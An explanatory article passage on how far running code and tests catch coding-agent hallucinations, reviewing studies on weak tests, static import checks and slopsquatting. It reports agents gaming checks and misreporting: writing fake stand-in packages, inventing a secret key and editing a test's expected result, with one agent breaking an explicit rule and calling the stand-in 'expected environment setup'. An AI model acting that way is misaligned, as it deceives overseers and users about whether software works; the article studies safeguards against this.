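Success on the hidden tests rose by 11 to 34 percentage points across all the models. Some of this gain may come simply from having a second attempt. The gap between visible and hidden test results also widened for every model, which suggests that some revisions passed the visible test without solving the whole problem. For GPT-4.1, the gap grew from less than one point to 13.

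More recent results show a similar difference between code that compiles and code that works. In *Generative Compilation* (2026), models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.3 Codex revised their programs after seeing compiler errors, and the average share that failed to compile fell from 65.9% to 20.7%. Giving the models compiler feedback while they were still writing reduced that share further, to 13.1%. *PROBE* (2026) found that feedback raised the share of programs that passed their tests by only about five percentage points on average. The two papers used different models and tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable.

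The benefit also depends on the model. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), four models attempted 32 problems that models had often failed. All four improved when they saw runtime errors and failed tests, but DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which reason before answering, improved more than DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini.

### What the loop costs

Each error uses time and tokens even if the agent recovers. Shan and colleagues measured this overhead in runs of SWE-agent and also built a tool that checks an agent's next command before it runs. The tool reads the command and any Python script it would start, and looks for the files, modules and names they need. If it cannot determine whether something exists, it lets the command through.

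On 2,508 actions from failed runs, 94% of the tool's warnings were correct, and judging by its reported scores, it found about 72% of the actions that relied on something missing. A typical check took 1.5 milliseconds. In live tests on 79 tasks where such errors had occurred, the tool reduced running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%, but the agents solved about as many tasks as without it. This suggests that the errors mostly wasted effort and seldom decided whether the agent succeeded, which fits Willison's argument.

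In some projects, agents can do almost as well without running code. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex 200 real bugs from SWE-bench. The agents could run the project's code freely in one condition, while in another their instructions forbade it and the project's dependencies were not installed.

The ban lowered the average success rate by 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Under the ban, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and took about half as long. The agents could still search and read the project's files, which probably helped them find the correct names. The result may not hold for a new program or an unfamiliar library, where the agent has less existing code to consult.

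### When an invented name causes no error

Suppose a model adds this special case to the password function:

```python
if users.empty:
    return users.make_default_rows()    # invented function
```

If every test uses a table with at least one user, Python does not look up `make_default_rows` during testing. The error appears when somebody first loads an empty table, perhaps months later. Willison recognises this danger and writes that he has almost always regretted assuming that a rarely used part of a program worked.

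Some functions accept parameters that they do not use. In Python, two asterisks let a function collect any extra named parameters:

```python
def save_users(users, path, **options):
    separator = options.get("separator", ",")
    users.to_csv(path, sep=separator)

save_users(users, "users.csv", encrypt=True)    # runs, but encrypts nothing
```

The function reads only `separator` and ignores `encrypt`, so the call succeeds but leaves the file unencrypted, even though the code appears to encrypt it. A test that checks only whether the file exists would pass. JavaScript functions often take their settings as a single object, and they usually ignore unknown settings too.

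Outdated parameters can also go unnoticed. In tests by Misra and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini used Seaborn's old `bw` parameter, and the error came from a check the researchers had written specifically to reject it. Without that check, the program might have run and drawn a chart.

Invented packages are the most serious exception to Willison's argument. An agent may respond to a `ModuleNotFoundError` by installing the missing package, which is what a slopsquatting attacker wants. The next import then succeeds, so the agent continues as if the problem were solved.

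Agents sometimes refuse suggestions to install software. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes a test in which an error message in a project's code recommended an unrelated package, and every agent refused to install it. The same models were less sceptical of instructions in files they had more reason to trust, such as the project's list of requirements.

Running the code is also no protection against false claims about working code, though Willison's definition of hallucination excludes these.

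### How many wrong programs pass their tests

An agent can stop too early because its own tests are too easy. Lin and colleagues tested two commercial agents and found that between 81% and 100% of their failed bug fixes had passed the agents' own checks. Running the same checks again would not have exposed the remaining errors.

The official tests also miss many errors. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs that people had screened for quality. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents. The top agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

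Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests in two ways. They first looked for relevant lines that no test ran and had a language model write tests that reached them. They then had a model write incorrect patches that still passed, and added tests to reject those patches.

Tests can run a line without checking it properly. In one example, the web framework Django had to pass a database password to another program as text. The developers' fix converted the password with `str()`, but 25 of the agents' patches did not. All 25 passed the original test because it used only a text password, though a password stored as a number would have caused an error.

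*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django patch with the opposite problem. The patch changed how the `escape` function handles special characters, and the tests checked that function's output. But the `urlize` function also had to change, and no test ran the affected part of it.

Stricter tests are not always more accurate. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies and benchmarks and warns that extra tests can reject valid solutions. In one of those studies, 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' own fix. Yu and colleagues tried to remove tests that were too specific to one solution, but they used language models for many of these judgements, so some of the 2,184 rejected patches may be correct. A different audit, cited in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), found that 7.8%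 of accepted patches failed the developers' own tests.

These rates cover all kinds of errors in bug fixes, and most of the wrong patches probably contained ordinary bugs, so the rates do not measure how many hallucinations survive testing. Tests would also miss an invented name on a line they never run.

### Imports that pass a static check but fail in practice

Before an agent can run a project's tests, it has to install the right packages, and it may wrongly conclude that it has done so. *EnvBench* (2025) introduced a set of projects for measuring how well agents install the right packages. For Python, it uses a static check for missing imports.

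Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SetupX*, compared such checks with running the code. They used a setup tool from EnvBench on 100 Python projects. Pyright found no missing imports in 90% of them, but only 38% passed when a separate agent tried to import the packages in the finished environments.

Pyright can confirm that a package's files are present, but importing the package also runs some of its code. That code may fail because a system library is missing or another package is the wrong version.

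Failed imports may not explain the whole gap, because the 38% matches the tool's overall pass rate in an audit that also covered tests and documented commands. Language models carried out the audit, which Zhou and colleagues designed to evaluate their own setup tool, also called SetupX. The comparison is still a good reason not to treat a clean static check as evidence that a program will run.

### Stand-ins for missing packages

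Even a successful import does not show that the package is real, because an agent can write a fake one. Matter tested how often agents do this, using four projects that each required a package the agent had no legitimate way to get. One package, for example, was on a company server that the agent could not reach. The honest response was to report the problem. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a stand-in or changed the tests, so every run with passing tests counted as fabrication.

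The main experiments used the SetupX tool with the model Qwen3.5-Plus. Without a rule against stand-ins, the agent fabricated the package in all 16 runs. In another 24 runs, the prompt forbade the agent to write its own version of a missing package and told it to report that setup was impossible. The agent still fabricated the package in 15 of these runs, refused in five, and reached the step limit in four.

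Some agents mentioned the rule and then broke it. One considered writing a stand-in, acknowledged that the instructions forbade this, and checked whether it could reach the real package. When it could not, it wrote the stand-in anyway and described it as "expected environment setup". Rules in the project's documentation worked even less well, and the agent fabricated the package in 21 of 24 runs, often without opening the file containing the rule.

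Fabrication extended beyond packages. Matter added a security check to a real project, and the check needed a secret key that the agent did not have. The agent invented a key, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the test's expected result to match.

Matter then built a simpler agent, MinimalSetupAgent, to find out which safeguards worked. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended in fabrication:

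| Safeguard | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| The same, plus a rule against stand-ins | 2 | 0 |
| A direct instruction to stop and explain the problem | 3 | 0 |
| The direct instruction and a reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

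A reporting tool alone made no difference, because neither model used it. The direct instruction, which also forbade stand-ins, prevented most fabrication. But in the 13 runs where Qwen did not fabricate the package, it continued until it reached the step limit. When the reporting tool ended the run, Qwen reported the problem in 15 of 16 runs. The safeguards did not make the agents give up too easily, since the agents still set up a solvable project in every run.

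Each result covers only 16 runs on two projects, and the experiment included only two models. An agent that fabricated packages in 17% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of fabricating none in 16 independent runs. The results therefore show a large improvement over fabrication in every run, but not that the safeguards always work.

The setup tool also affected the results. When Matter added the best combination of safeguards to Repo2Run, another setup tool, all 16 runs still ended in fabrication. Repo2Run's prompt included a reminder at every step to make the tests pass. Fabrication fell to zero after Matter replaced this prompt, removed the reminder and changed how the agent selected its tools. In SetupX, changing how the agent selected its tools was enough.

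*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) also found that an agent's response to an error depends on how it receives the error. Two models had to produce a result from data they had no permission to read. In the ordinary setup, one invented a result file in two of six runs and the other in three of six. With an added software layer that changed how errors reached them, they reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing. These samples are even smaller, but they suggest that a clear report of failure can prevent an agent from inventing a success.

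### What a passing test leaves open

A stand-in undermines the check that Willison relies on, because the tests no longer use the real package. Krentsel and colleagues describe three ways in which a test can accept software that its users would reject. The examples in the last column apply these to the password function:

| Gap | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement gap | the written requirements and what people want | the requirements ask for hashed passwords but do not rule out a method that attackers can easily break |
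| Evaluation gap | what the requirements say and what the tests enforce | the tests check only the first password, so they miss the loop that skips the last one |
| Model gap | the conditions assumed in testing and the real environment | the tests use a stand-in for `securehashlib`, which does not exist outside the test machine |

"Model" here means a model of the environment, not a language model. In this framework, an invented function is a false assumption about the environment. A test that uses the real library exposes the error immediately, but the code passes a test that uses a stand-in for the library, because the stand-in is built on the same assumption.

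Developers often have good reasons to use stand-ins in tests. For example, a test of a payment system should not charge a real card. But a stand-in may accept parameters that the real service rejects, or fail to enforce the service's limits on how many requests a program can send. A passing test then shows only that the code works with the stand-in.

Better tests can narrow the evaluation gap, and a formal proof can close it. Neither can show that the requirements are right or that the assumed environment matches the real one. Krentsel and colleagues describe an optimiser that had to speed up a database. It made the database about six times faster by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them. Every test passed, but the database would have lost real users' data.

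Adding automated reviewers may not help if they all rely on the same requirements and assumptions. Krentsel and colleagues recommend getting evidence from outside the loop, such as people's judgement of what the software does and gradual release to small groups of users. To check for missing packages, developers could also rebuild the project on a clean machine that installs packages only from approved registries. This would expose a stand-in package that the agent had installed on its own machine, but not one it had saved in the project's files.
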